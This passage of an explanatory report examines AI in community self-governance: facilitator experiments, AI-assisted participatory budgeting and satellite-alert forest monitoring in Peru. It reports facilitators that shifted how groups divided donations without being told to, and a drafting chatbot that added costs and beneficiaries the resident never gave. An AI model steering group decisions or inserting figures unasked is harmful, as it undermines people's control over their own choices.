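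Part of the gain probably came from more agreement rather than better information. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, and only unanimous votes could count as correct. In some groups, at most one member had seen enough ratings by the end to identify A. Of these groups, 25 of the 56 with a facilitator still chose A, compared with 6 of the 28 without. The shared facilitator did increase the average number of private facts about A that members disclosed, from 1.7 to 2.3, but the private facilitator made no significant difference.

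Good record-keeping is a simpler explanation for some of the improvement. The summaries listed the exceptional ratings mentioned so far for each candidate, and the correct choice depends on how many each candidate has. A human note-taker could have made the same lists. The shared facilitator's instructions also named the attributes on which each member had private information, which the chair of a real meeting would seldom know.

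Alsobay and colleagues asked 281 groups of five to choose a city for a sporting event. Some groups had no help, and others saw a single message urging them to share what they knew. The rest had either a human facilitator without professional training or an AI facilitator that posted every 90 seconds. Groups with the AI shared more information because it got the least active members to take part more, but neither the human nor the AI facilitators significantly changed the groups' decisions.

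The information members started with may explain the difference. Everyone in the city groups began with information favouring the same wrong city, so the groups could agree early and see no reason to look further. In the hiring task, members' information pointed to three different candidates. Córdova and colleagues also used a newer model and timed its messages to the conversation, so it is unclear from the two experiments which change mattered. If the starting information mattered, a facilitator would help an irrigation association least when all its members share the same mistaken belief about why the canal runs dry.

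### Speaking, satisfaction and steering

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports studies in which groups of three discussed how to divide donations among charities, with $7,200 of real money at stake overall. Each group held three five-minute discussions. The first study, with 204 people, compared three language models as facilitators and found no significant difference in how much they increased agreement. In the second, with 675 people, each group had one discussion without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that mainly summarised, and one with a facilitator that looked for problems such as uneven participation or hasty agreement.

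Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement in the second study either. On a scale of 0 to 100, agreement rose by 29 points without a facilitator, 32 with the summariser and 26 with the problem-spotter. There was little room for improvement, since more than half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in complete agreement.

Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the transcripts don't show this. Members' turns were about as uneven as without a facilitator, and the three members together took 14 turns instead of 15. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". The number of turns is an imperfect measure, because people can feel included when somebody acknowledges the little they say. But participants also rated how far they had felt heard after each discussion, averaging 4.4 out of 5 with either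 facilitator and 4.5 without one. Satisfaction with the outcome averaged 4.5 in all three conditions. The preference for facilitation may partly reflect its novelty.

The facilitators also changed how groups divided the money. The Global Fund for Women's average share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-spotter than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summariser. A group that checked only whether its members agreed would have missed this shift. Neither facilitator was told to favour any charity, and the summariser was told not to suggest amounts. Parisi and colleagues noticed that facilitators often repeated the divisions members had proposed, including unusual ones, and suggest that the repetition made these proposals a reference point for the others. This analysis was exploratory and does not explain why that charity received a smaller share.

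### A rulebook for staying silent

A facilitator that speaks less has fewer opportunities to steer. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, had a language model work out when to speak. In their first live study, 432 people in groups of three held an open discussion, negotiated over money and chose a charity. The facilitator followed instructions that the researchers had written for each task. A model then read transcripts and participants' feedback and drafted general rules. Another model, whose judgements the researchers had checked against people's, compared the messages from each version of the rules with those from the previous version.

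The result was 53 rules in ordinary English. One is that the facilitator must stay silent when messages arrive less than 20 seconds apart. Another is a recommendation to ask a specific quiet member to respond to a specific point. A third is that the facilitator should refuse to break a deadlock for the group and should encourage members to design a fair method of their own. This third rule comes closer to protecting group capacity than anything else the designers of these facilitators tried.

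In the second live study, 462 new participants did the same tasks with a facilitator that followed the rulebook. This facilitator took a quarter fewer turns. Reported friction fell from 1.60 to 1.42 out of 5, and people felt slightly more comfortable speaking. The task results did not differ significantly, although the share of negotiations that ended in a valid division of the money fell from 85% to 77%, a drop large enough to matter if it is real. Participants also rated the quieter facilitator as less productive. They had started with lower expectations of AI, which accounts for most but not all of that gap.

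The two studies involved different people at different times, and Liu and colleagues did not randomly assign participants to a facilitator, so some of the differences could come from who took part. Neither study included groups without a facilitator, so there may have been more friction with the rulebook than there would have been with no facilitator.

The rulebook would appeal to a self-governing group mainly because people can read it. The facilitator records which rules it relied on each time it speaks or stays silent. An irrigation association could review that record at its annual meeting and remove a rule that had annoyed everyone, which participants in the study could not do. This would put the facilitator under the group's collective-choice rules.

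### Why the losers' acceptance matters

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the willingness of people who wanted a different outcome to accept a decision as legitimate. A state can usually enforce a law on those who withhold their consent. An irrigation association without paid guards has much less power to enforce its decisions, because a farmer who lost the vote can still open a sluice gate at night. If enough losers do this, Ostrom's conditional promise breaks down and the winners stop complying too.

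In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), Fulay, Ravi and colleagues tested whether people accept a loss more readily after hearing from those on the other side. The 181 participants voted on three proposals about work, such as raising the US minimum wage to $30 an hour, and then learned that each decision had gone against them. Before learning the results, about half saw a map of other people's predicted support for the proposal. They opened at least three profiles from across the range and could listen to recordings of those people describing their experiences. Separately, an AI had earlier interviewed about half of all participants for 45 minutes each, and the recordings came from these interviews.

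Among people who had not been interviewed, seeing the map raised trust in the process by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decisions by 0.77. Stated willingness to comply rose by only 0.34, which was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The interview made people feel more heard, but it also weakened the map's effect on trust to an estimated increase of about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had been interviewed felt more invested and so took the loss harder. Other groups that ask members for long, personal contributions and then outvote them may face the same problem.

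The comparison group saw little more than the result and a brief justification, so almost any decent explanation might have increased trust. The experiment cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of hearing a stranger's voice or seeing how opinions were spread. Participants also had no actual rule to obey. They reported their willingness to comply on a questionnaire, whereas an irrigator's compliance can be checked by the water level downstream.

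The experiment also shows that a process can seem legitimate when it isn't. The researchers had fixed the results in advance and chose the profiles on each person's map so that average support matched the announced outcome. One participant suspected, largely correctly, that the percentages were not real, but felt reassured after hearing their own recording among the profiles. A dishonest organiser could use the same display to get the losing side to accept a decision that the group never made.

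### Where the four results move together

Each row in the table below compares groups or people who had the AI tool with those who did not, except the rulebook row, which compares two facilitators. The chatbot row is from Li and colleagues' experiment, in which a chatbot questioned some of the 1,173 participants before their groups talked.

| Experiment | Decision quality | Equality of speaking | Satisfaction | Perceived legitimacy |
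|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a city | No significant change | Least active members did more | Little change | Not reported |
| Hiring a professor | Higher | No change | Ratings of the discussion unchanged | Not measured |
| Dividing donations | No correct answer; agreement unchanged | No change | Facilitation preferred; ratings flat | Not measured |
| Learned rulebook | Task results not significantly different | Not reported | Less friction; facilitator rated lower | Not measured |
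| Chatbot before discussion | Not measured; arguments better | Not reported | No clear lasting change | Not measured |
| Seeing others' experiences | Not measured; result fixed | No discussion | Not measured | Higher; compliance uncertain |

No experiment showed a clear improvement in more than one of the four results. Participation rose in groups choosing a city, but their choices did not get better. Hiring decisions improved without people speaking more equally. People dividing donations preferred facilitators that changed neither agreement nor participation. Parisi and colleagues write that participants also trusted the facilitated process more, but the paper lists no question about trust.

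The largest gap in the research is that no study measured both decision quality and legitimacy in the same groups. A commons needs both, because a water schedule fails if it allocates more water than the canal carries or if the people who lose out under it ignore it.

### Once the facilitator is gone

None of the experiments with live facilitators was designed to measure how a group does once its facilitator is gone. Córdova and colleagues warn that groups could grow used to the help and become less able to organise themselves, but they did not test this.

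The charity study provides a rough check, because groups held discussions with and without a facilitator in random order. Agreement rose by 25 points in the discussion without a facilitator when it came first, and by 33 when it came last, after two discussions with facilitators. This shows no sign of harm from the earlier facilitation, but the difference could be due to chance. It could also be due to practice, because no group held all three discussions without a facilitator.

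Li and colleagues come closer to a real test, because their chatbot improved discussions in which it took no part. Before the discussions, chatbot users also reported understanding the opposing side's reasons better than other participants did. Most such differences disappeared afterwards, apparently because talking to real opponents gave everyone some of the same benefit. No one tested whether the groups would argue better at a second meeting.

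Studies of individuals give mixed results on how AI help affects later work without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people gave up sooner and did worse alone after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI help. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no such harm, and some of the gains lasted into a follow-up exercise without AI. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) tested a tool that made people reflect on their task. After the researchers removed it, its former users gave an AI assistant clearer instructions than other people did, scoring 14.4 against 11.1 out of 39. A facilitator that asks questions might therefore have more lasting benefits than one that provides answers, but group members also need to keep listening to one another. In *Breaking Barriers or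 Building Dependency?* (2025), students in debate teams felt increasingly dependent on a language model, and one said that the focus on its output had made listening less important.

All the live-facilitation experiments used strangers who met online once and talked for minutes. Such groups are well suited to testing whether a well-timed question brings out a missing fact, because researchers assign the facilitator at random and the participants have no old quarrels. They provide much less evidence about neighbours who have shared a canal for thirty years. Those neighbours may already know who has inspected the upper gate, in which case a facilitator has little to add. Córdova and colleagues mention an experiment with professionals from a single company, in which an AI teammate did not significantly improve team performance.

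Lasting groups also have hierarchies that groups of strangers lack. A neutral prompt from an AI facilitator could give a junior member an opening that the chair never would, but it could also expose someone who has good reason to keep quiet. The poor woman at the Zimbabwean water point would be unlikely to criticise the leading family just because software had invited her to speak.

The effects could also change with repeated use. A small bias in how a facilitator summarises proposals could shift the budget in the same direction every year. After twenty meetings, members might have learned to ask the quiet farmer to speak, or they might leave that to the software. An association could find out which by holding every fourth meeting without the facilitator and counting how often members ask someone who has not yet spoken for their view.

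## Participatory budgeting with AI: proposals, shortlists, ballots and rules

Residents of a large city cannot discuss its budget in a single conversation, but through participatory budgeting they can propose projects and vote on which ones the city should pay for. The practice began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989 and has since spread to more than 7,000 cities, according to *Generative AI as a catalyst for democratic Innovation* (Sousa, Machado and Vaz, 2025). Infant mortality and poverty fell more in Brazilian cities that adopted it than in comparable cities that did not, but a study in Peru found no significant improvement in water services.

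São Paulo runs a participatory budgeting cycle every year. For 2026, the city set aside R$10 million for each of its 32 subprefectures, or R$320 million in all (Prefeitura de São Paulo, 2026). According to the mayor's message for that year, residents submit proposals and a participatory council ranks them. City departments check whether each proposal is feasible, and the council can appeal against their findings. Residents then vote online for projects in each area.

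Participatory budgeting gives residents a say in spending, as Ostrom's third principle recommends. In São Paulo, residents also helped design the process. When the city reworked its budget hearings in 2019, government and civil society were equally represented, according to Prefeitura de São Paulo. AI could now take over work at every stage, and residents' control depends on whether they can see and contest what it does.

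### Help with writing proposals

Residents often bring a vague idea, such as "improve traffic safety", that someone has to turn into a specific project with a cost, such as three streetlights and a crossing at a named junction. Municipal staff or community experts usually help with this, but a few of them may have to serve hundreds of residents. Sousa, Machado and Vaz propose a chatbot that would ask what problem the resident wants to solve, draft the proposal, check it against the budget rules and point out similar proposals.

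In their illustration, a resident called Ana asks for a computer lab at a community centre, with perhaps ten computers and Wi-Fi. The chatbot's draft adds volunteer training, a cost of $15,000 and more than 200 beneficiaries, none of which Ana mentioned. She keeps formal control because she can delete anything she dislikes, but she may have no way to check the cost. Voters would compare her project with others on that figure. If a staff member had supplied it, she could have asked where it came from. The chatbot would need to show her the past projects behind its estimate.

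The claim that such help makes participation broader or fairer rests on argument, without measurements to support it. Participation in São Paulo rose from 2,097 people in 2019 to 12,354 in 2020, but AI did not cause the increase. The city had moved the process from meetings to an online platform, Participe+, during the pandemic.

Later work on São Paulo mostly sets out plans. *Leveraging AI to Enhance Proposal Development in Participatory Budgeting Processes* (Sousa, Vaz and Machado) identifies what a writing tool would need, such as suggestions that fit the context. *Digital Divide, Digital Capabilities and Feasibility* (Kersting and Vaz, 2026) describes knowledge of what is feasible as an important factor in the city's process and examines how AI could supply it.

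Domingues, Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Scalable e-Participation through LLM-Assisted Proposal Writing and Summarisation*, measured the quality of the text their system produced. Using real participatory budgeting data, the system turned informal ideas into proposals that complied with the rules, and they found no invented content. This shows that the drafting works, but not that more residents take part or that poorer residents win more projects.

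A city could test the tool's effects by offering it in a random half of its districts and recording who submits proposals, how many pass the feasibility check and how many win. To measure group capacity, it could withdraw the tool the following year and see whether residents had learned to write feasible proposals without it.

Such a trial should also count the reviewers' hours. If proposals are easier to write, residents will probably submit more of them, and the council and departments will have to read them, much as curl's volunteers had to check every bug report. Sousa, Machado and Vaz also warn that wealthier and better-educated residents may use AI more effectively and crowd out other residents. In São Paulo, at least, nobody has to use software at this stage, because the city told residents at the 2026 hearings that they could hand in their ideas on a paper form (Prefeitura de São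 Paulo, 2026).

### Sorting proposals on a platform

Brazil's national participation platform, Brasil Participativo, collected over 36,000 proposals in a few months. Pinos explains in *From Chaos to Insight* that sorting them by hand was not feasible, partly because they had to fit the government's official categories. The team used BERTopic, a program that groups texts with similar meanings, to classify the proposals and recommend them to users.

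Brasil Participativo runs on Decidim, an open-source platform developed in Barcelona, and Pinos's description appears on the Decidim community's own website. Any city can inspect or change Decidim's code. But whoever runs an installation controls its settings, so a resident whose proposal lands in the wrong category depends on the operator to move it. São Paulo's open-government office has the same control over Participe+, which the city built on Consul, another open-source platform. Open code makes a city less dependent on a supplier, but it doesn't give residents a vote on how the software sorts their proposals.

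Sorting does little harm if people can still find every proposal. Hamburg uses similar software to summarise public comments, and Sousa, Machado and Vaz report that one lesson there was to link each summary to the original statements. Residents can then check what the software left out.

### Predicting which projects will win

Shortlisting matters more than sorting because nobody can vote for a project that is not on the ballot. Cambridge, Massachusetts, received more than 1,300 proposals in one cycle and took months to cut them to 20. Committees usually do this work, often without clear criteria or records. In *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting*, Zambrano, Contet and colleagues (2026) argue that a documented algorithm could be cheaper and more transparent.

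They used the records of nine elections in Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw. For each city they gave a model the results of one election and had it predict how many votes each project would get in the next. The models received details such as a project's title, category and cost, but nothing about individual voters.

A language model did little better than chance when it was given a list of projects and asked for the most popular ones. Adding the previous results made its choices worse. Its predictions improved when it estimated each project's votes separately, and were usually best when it also saw the results of the most similar past projects.

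The table gives the best result for each election as Kendall's τ, which compares the predicted and actual order of every pair of projects. A τ of 1 means every pair is in the right order, 0.5 means about three in four are, and 0 is no better than chance.

| Election | Projects | Best conventional model (τ) | Best language model (τ) | Pairs the language model ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
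| Toulouse 2024 | 183 | 0.30 | 0.39 | About 70% |
| Wrocław 2017 | 50 | 0.44 | 0.54 | About 77% |
| Wrocław 2018 | 39 | 0.44 | 0.47 | About 74% |
| Warsaw 2022 | 129 | 0.40 | 0.54 | About 77% |
| Warsaw 2023 | 138 | 0.40 | 0.56 | About 78% |
| Warsaw 2024 | 118 | 0.37 | 0.53 | About 77% |

These figures somewhat overstate how well a city could expect to do, because each is the best of six methods and a city could not know beforehand which would do best. Using the full text of the proposals raised the best τ for Toulouse to 0.46 but did not improve the best result for Wrocław in 2017.

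A correlation of this size can help officials decide which proposals to examine first, but it is a poor basis for rejecting any. In Toulouse, 72 of the 183 projects won, and even the best-performing list would have had to include 140 projects to keep all the winners, which removes fewer than a quarter. In Wrocław, where only five of 50 projects won, one method needed a list of about five projects to keep all the winners, but the other five methods needed lists of between 16 and 29.

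The test was also narrower than the real task. The cities had published only the projects that people had already shortlisted, so the models were not tested on the hundreds of vague, duplicate or impossible ideas that committees reject.

### How past votes can keep new projects off the ballot

Zambrano and colleagues did not test whether their shortlists were fair to different districts or groups. They acknowledge that ranking projects by predicted votes favours the status quo.

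In a hypothetical town of ten voters, six live in the north and four in the south, and they vote only for projects in their own area. Every northern project in the records has six votes and every southern one has four. A model trained on these records will correctly predict the same totals for new projects. If two northern proposals and one southern proposal compete for two places on the ballot, the model will keep the two northern ones.

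The southerners now have nothing to vote for, and some may stop taking part. The next set of records then contains no southern projects, or fewer southern voters, and the model is even less likely to shortlist a southern project. It would exclude the south because its predictions were accurate, not because anyone programmed it to, so making it more accurate would not help.

A committee can also be biased, but a southern resident can argue with it. São Paulo's council can appeal when a department calls a project unfeasible, because feasibility can be checked against costs and land records. Proposers have a harder case to make when software rejects their projects because of predicted unpopularity, since only a vote could prove the prediction wrong.

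Zambrano and colleagues recommend combining the predictions with other criteria, such as diversity, and leaving the final list to people. They also note that proposers might learn which phrases lead to favourable predictions. That would make the proposals more alike and the predictions less reliable.

### Choosing how to count the votes

If all three proposals reach the ballot, the south's chances depend on how the town counts the votes. Suppose the budget is 100, the two northern projects cost 50 each and the southern one costs 40. Most cities use a greedy rule, which funds the project with the most votes, then the next, until the money runs out. The northern projects have six votes each, so they take the whole budget.

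The Method of Equal Shares instead gives each voter an equal part of the budget, here 10, to spend only on projects they voted for. The six northerners have 60 between them. After they pay 8.33 each for one project, they have 10 left in total, too little for the other. The four southerners have 40, exactly the price of their project.

| Project | Votes | Cost | Greedy rule | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
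| North, first | 6 | 50 | Funded | Funded |
| North, second | 6 | 50 | Funded | Not funded |
| South | 4 | 40 | Not funded | Funded |

Equal Shares resembles Ostrom's second principle because it treats all residents as having paid in the same amount and lets each group get a matching benefit. It also gives the south a reason to take part next year. But it leaves 10 unspent and produces less total benefit, if a voter's benefit is the money spent on projects they voted for. Under the greedy rule, six northerners get 100 each, a total of 600. Under Equal Shares, the six northerners get 50 each and four southerners get 40 each, a total of 460, or 77% as much.

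### Rules that a language model designed

Thach, Sha and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, looked for rules that lose less benefit while staying about as fair. In their system, a language model writes several rules as short computer programs. The system tests each rule on past elections and scores it on the total benefit it produces, subtracting a full point if its fairness falls below a threshold. The model then combines or modifies the better rules to produce new ones, and the system keeps the highest-scoring rules for the next round.

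To measure fairness, Thach and colleagues identify every set of projects that some group of voters agrees on and could pay for with its share of the budget. They check how much of the set's value the group's worst-off member receives. In the town, the northerners could afford either of their two projects and the southerners could afford their one project, making three claims. The greedy rule satisfies two, so it scores 0.67. Equal Shares scores 1 because the two northern projects are worth the same to the northerners.

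The researchers used 617 real elections from the United States, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands. They developed the rules on elections with fewer than 1,000 voters and also tested them on larger ones. The table gives average results for the larger elections in which people simply approved projects.

| Rule | Total benefit, as a share of the maximum | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 0.97 | 0.69 |
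| Equal Shares, remainder unspent | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Equal Shares, with a standard way to spend the remainder | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| AI-designed rule | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Equal Shares, with the AI-designed rule for the remainder | 0.77 | 0.94 |

The AI-designed rule is much fairer than the greedy rule. It provides slightly more benefit than the completed version of Equal Shares but is slightly less fair, so it is not a clear improvement.

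One of the designed rules is short enough to check by hand. It funds projects in order of this score:

score = √(share of voters who approve the project) / (1 + cost/budget)

Each northern project scores √0.6 / 1.5 = 0.52, and the southern one scores √0.4 / 1.4 = 0.45, so the rule funds both northern projects, just as the greedy rule does. The southern project would have to cost about 22 or less to come first. The formula makes it harder for expensive projects to win, but it doesn't account for which voters have already got something.

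A good average can hide this weakness. Equal Shares is proven to give at least one member of any sufficiently large like-minded group what the group's share would buy, to within one project. The only evidence for the AI-designed rule is its performance on past elections.

Residents could still contest such a rule more easily than a prediction about their project, because anyone with a calculator can apply it to a few examples. The choices behind the search for the rule are less visible. Thach and colleagues also measured benefit by the number of approved projects that win, regardless of cost. By that measure, a greedy rule achieved almost the same benefit as the AI-designed one (0.984 against 0.986) and was fairer (0.967 against 0.941). A city would have to decide what counts as a benefit before judging which rule was better, and residents are as qualified as programmers to decide that.

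### Ballots filled in by language models

Turnout in participatory budgeting is usually low, which is one reason researchers have tested whether AI could vote on residents' behalf. Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Voting*, gave GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, both now old models, a list of 24 Zurich projects on which 180 students had voted. When told nothing about the students' preferences, GPT-4 favoured transport projects, while LLaMA-2 favoured cheap projects and projects for children.

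When GPT-4 was given a student's stated interests, typically a little over two of its five choices matched the student's own. It also applied those interests too literally, giving a larger share of votes to the student's own district or favourite kind of project than the students did, who gave only about half. Reversing the order of the list or the project numbers changed the overall ranking, even though the models gave convincing reasons for each ballot. A resident who checked only their own ballot would not notice this error.

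In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) tested six language models on a real participatory budget in Aarau, Switzerland. The city had used Equal Shares, and surveys recorded voters' backgrounds and preferences. On a measure that compares choices between pairs of options, the models' ballots matched those of individual voters only 5.7% of the time on average. In US national elections, where voters make a single choice, the match was 84.5%.

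The winning projects in Aarau matched much better than the ballots did. The match averaged 69.9% under Equal Shares and a similar proportional rule, 31.6% higher than under the greedy rule. The study's journal version, *Generative AI voting* (2026), likewise describes fair collective choice as resilient to the models' biases.

Much of this resilience comes from the counting rule, so it is weak evidence of how well the models understand people. Equal Shares funds many cheap projects that need little support, and these tend to win no matter who votes. When the researchers left out 80% of Aarau's voters, 84% of the winners stayed the same. Equal Shares also picks more winners, which makes a match more likely, and its advantage fell to 22.8% when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners. A conventional prediction model did slightly better than the language models.

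Equal Shares can tolerate errors that cancel out, but not errors that all go the same way. In the town of ten, suppose one southerner's AI votes for the northern projects by mistake. The southern project's three remaining supporters have only 30, so it loses. If all four southerners' AIs make the same mistake, Equal Shares funds both northern projects. A large city has more room for random errors, but a model biased towards transport on everyone's ballot would still shift the budget towards it.

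### Standing in for people who do not vote

Majumdar and colleagues also tested whether AI could stand in for people likely to abstain. They removed voters whose survey answers suggested little engagement, weak digital skills or low trust, and replaced some of them with AI. The AI restored more of the original result when the removed voters came from these groups than when they were picked at random.

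But these people had all voted in Aarau, which is how the researchers knew the right answer. Residents who really stay at home may want different things. Majumdar and colleagues do not advocate replacing voters, and say the aim should be to make the stand-ins unnecessary. But the stand-ins could become more necessary, because a city that gets a plausible result without its absent residents has less reason to find out why they are absent. The budget could then improve while the group's capacity declines.

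Bias remains a problem in newer models. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) had models vote on 48 Swiss referendums. GPT-5.4 matched the public's decision 97.9% of the time, but Grok did so only 60.4% of the time. Grok voted yes on three of the 48, and Mistral on eight. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, so the bias was against change itself. In a budget vote, where every project is a change, such a bias might work against unfamiliar ideas.

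Even GPT-5.4's score does not show that it can represent a voter. Past referendum results are public, so the model may have learned some of them in training. And an AI that always sided with the town's northern majority would match every result under the greedy rule while misrepresenting four voters in ten.

Letting residents help build their own AI may not solve this. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, worked with 12 people in the UK to create agents that would express their preferences about household energy. At the start, all the participants wanted an agent that would advise them and act only with their permission. Most came to believe that their agent represented them well. When Fell later compared participants' answers with their agents' answers to the same questions, the match was mixed, and the agents' answers were more alike and more decisive. Fell concludes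 that taking part can make people trust an agent too much. The study is small and concerns energy, but in a budget vote, too, many people have no settled view until somebody asks them, which is the feature Fell thinks matters.

Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, went further and removed the votes. In 24 small budgeting exercises, with about 75 online participants each, language models chose projects from the descriptions, the costs and voters' details such as age, sex and education. They did about as well as when they had the votes, and sometimes better. This may be partly because the models handled tables of votes badly. Zambrano and colleagues object that a city could use such a tool to run a budget without asking anyone to vote.

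### Where residents keep control

| Stage | Who did the work before | What AI does | Who can contest the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Residents, with help from staff | Drafts and checks proposals | The author, before submitting |
| Sorting | Platform staff | Groups similar proposals | The author, if the category is visible |
| Shortlisting | Committees and officials | Predicts votes | Proposers, if they can appeal |
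| Counting rule | Officials and researchers | Designs formulas | Anyone who can follow the formula, if the city lets residents choose |
| Voting | Residents | Predicts or fills in ballots | The voter, if the AI must ask first |

AI help with writing proposals leaves residents the most control, because the author can read the draft and discard it before submitting it. An AI-designed counting rule could also leave them a good deal of control if the city publishes it before the vote and residents can reject it.

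Shortlisting with AI leaves residents less say, since voters never see the projects it removes. AI ballots leave them the least, because the vote is their chance to overrule the writers, officials and software involved in earlier stages, and they lose that chance if software also votes. Under Ostrom's third principle, this loss of say should matter, but none of these experiments tested whether residents trust or maintain their projects less when AI takes over these decisions. The experiments mostly measured the tools' accuracy, such as how well a model predicts votes.

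A city that wants to use predictions for its shortlist could reserve a few places on the ballot for proposals chosen at random from those the software ranked low. Southern projects would then sometimes reach the voters, and if they won, residents would have evidence against the software's predictions.

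## Monitoring by satellites and algorithms

Ostrom's fourth principle says that the people who check whether rules are kept should be users or answer to users. In the field studies, the presence of accountable monitors correlated more strongly with success (phi = 0.79) than the presence of monitors in general (phi = 0.59). Satellites, cameras and machine-learning models can now monitor a forest or an encyclopedia more closely than volunteers could. If the principle is right, the effect of these tools should depend on who receives and acts on the results, as well as on how accurate the tools are.

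### Deterrence and assurance

Monitoring deters people who would otherwise break a rule. It also assures those who comply that others are complying too.

Suppose one of the five lake users considers taking 10 extra fish. Let g be the gain from cheating, p the chance of paying a penalty for it, and F the size of the penalty. Cheating does not pay on average if

p × F ≥ g

If p is 0.2, the penalty must be at least 50 fish, which is five normal harvests. Raising p to 0.6 cuts the necessary penalty to about 17 fish, less than two harvests. Better detection therefore lets a group use milder penalties, which people may find easier to accept.

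p depends on response as well as detection. If a camera catches 60% of offences and an office follows up a third of them, p is 0.2 again and the penalty must go back up to 50. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, even perfect detection cannot deter anyone. Lebanon may have this problem. *Community-Based Monitoring (CBM) in Practice* (Argyriou, Brofeldt and Theilade, 2026) describes a scheme there in which citizens report illegal logging and dumping through an app or a hotline. A local organisation checks the reports and passes them to the authorities, but the penalties are too low to discourage profitable offences.

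False alarms also weaken deterrence, since people who may be punished anyway have less reason to comply. If q is the chance that an innocent user pays the penalty, the condition becomes (p − q) × F ≥ g. With p at 0.6 and q at 0.2, the penalty must be 25 fish instead of 17.

Monitoring reassures the other users only if they can see the results, so a camera that sends its results only to a ministry may deter poachers without reassuring anyone in the village. Seeing the results could also discourage people if cheating is more common than they had thought.

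### Trials in six countries

Most of the field studies could not separate the effect of monitoring from the effect of being the kind of group that chooses to monitor. In *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, Slough, Rubenson and colleagues dealt with this by assigning monitoring at random. Their coordinated trials in six countries covered 400 communities that were offered a monitoring programme and 347 that were not. Purohit describes the sites in a policy brief of the same title.

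| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Communities without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Urban surface water | Pollution by individuals and industry | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
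| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

Each programme trained monitors and paid them to report on the resource every month or every quarter for at least a year. All the programmes used some technology, such as water-level sensors in Brazil, though most of it was not AI. Residents learned the results from fliers, posters or meetings. In every country except China, the standard programme also included community workshops and sent the results to at least one body that managed the resource.

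Across the six countries, monitoring reduced overuse and pollution. Users also became more satisfied with the resource and knew more about it, including what was damaging it. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues describe all these effects as modest. The resource benefited most where the problem had been worst. These results extend Ostrom's principle a little, because outside organisations introduced the monitoring, whereas the communities she studied had developed their own.

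Stewardship, the closest measure of group capacity, combined people's disapproval of damaging the resource with their willingness to help protect it. Monitoring had no consistent effect on stewardship, which rose in Liberia and fell in Peru. The researchers attribute the difference to each place's existing institutions.

The trials mostly tested monitoring in communities that wanted it. In Costa Rica, all the communities had expressed interest in taking part, according to the Dutch university WUR, and the organisers in Peru considered interest when choosing communities. The estimates for individual countries are less certain than the pooled ones. In Costa Rica, people seemed to extract less groundwater and the water seemed cleaner, but both estimates were imprecise.

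In five of the countries, at least 80% of the communities with a programme monitored the resource in every quarter. The exception was Brazil, where the trial took place in the dry north-eastern state of Ceará. Few of the 80 communities there took up monitoring, and activity declined during the year. Purohit notes that the partner organisations had a weaker local presence in Ceará and that the instruments did not work in every community.

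*Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* (2021) compared the communities to look for reasons. Monitoring was less likely where leaders or residents found it hard to coordinate, where physical obstacles blocked access to the water, where people had other sources, and where the supply varied little. These comparisons were exploratory, but they make sense. A village with a reliable river nearby gains little from measuring its well, and one whose leaders rarely agree will have trouble organising the measurements, however good the sensor is. This fits the earlier finding that a single feature does little for a group that lacks the others.

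### Satellite alerts in the Peruvian Amazon

The Peruvian trial is the closest of the six to a test of automated monitoring, because software picked out the places that people then checked on foot. *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring* (Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen, 2021) reports on 76 Indigenous communities in the Loreto region. On average, a community had 486 people and 6,493 hectares of land, too much to watch without help. Outsiders did most of the clearing, for timber, farms or coca, but community leaders said that individual families often had secret agreements with them, so the monitors had to watch their neighbours as well.

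Rainforest Foundation US designed and ran the programme. The organisers drew lots in public, watched by leaders of the Indigenous federations, to give 39 communities the programme and leave 37 without it. Each of the 39 was to choose three monitors. An algorithm compared satellite images on a grid of 30-metre squares and marked patches where trees had disappeared. The villages lacked reliable internet, so couriers travelled by river once a month to deliver the alerts on USB drives, according to Rainforest Foundation US's *Indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon equipped with remote sensing technology* (2021).

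The monitors loaded the alerts onto smartphones and walked to the marked places. They were paid to patrol once a month, regardless of how much forest was lost or how many reports they filed. They took their evidence to the village assembly, which decided whether to confront the intruders or call the authorities. In Ostrom's terms the monitors were accountable because they lived in the community, owed their position to it and reported to it, although an outside organisation paid them.

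The table shows how much less forest communities with the programme lost than communities without it. The estimates include three communities that were assigned the programme but never took part.

| Period | Estimated change per community | 95% interval | Publicised figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 8.4 hectares less loss | 19.4 less to 2.6 more | 52% drop |
| Second year | 3.3 hectares less loss | 13.6 less to 7.0 more | 21% drop |

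Rainforest Foundation US publicised the percentages without the intervals. The 52% comes from dividing 8.4 hectares by the average loss in communities without the programme, which must have been about 16 hectares. On the same scale, the interval runs from a 16% increase in forest loss to a 120% decrease. A decrease of more than 100% is impossible, and the trial was too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The foundation nonetheless used comparable reductions to estimate how much forest such programmes could save across Brazil and Peru.

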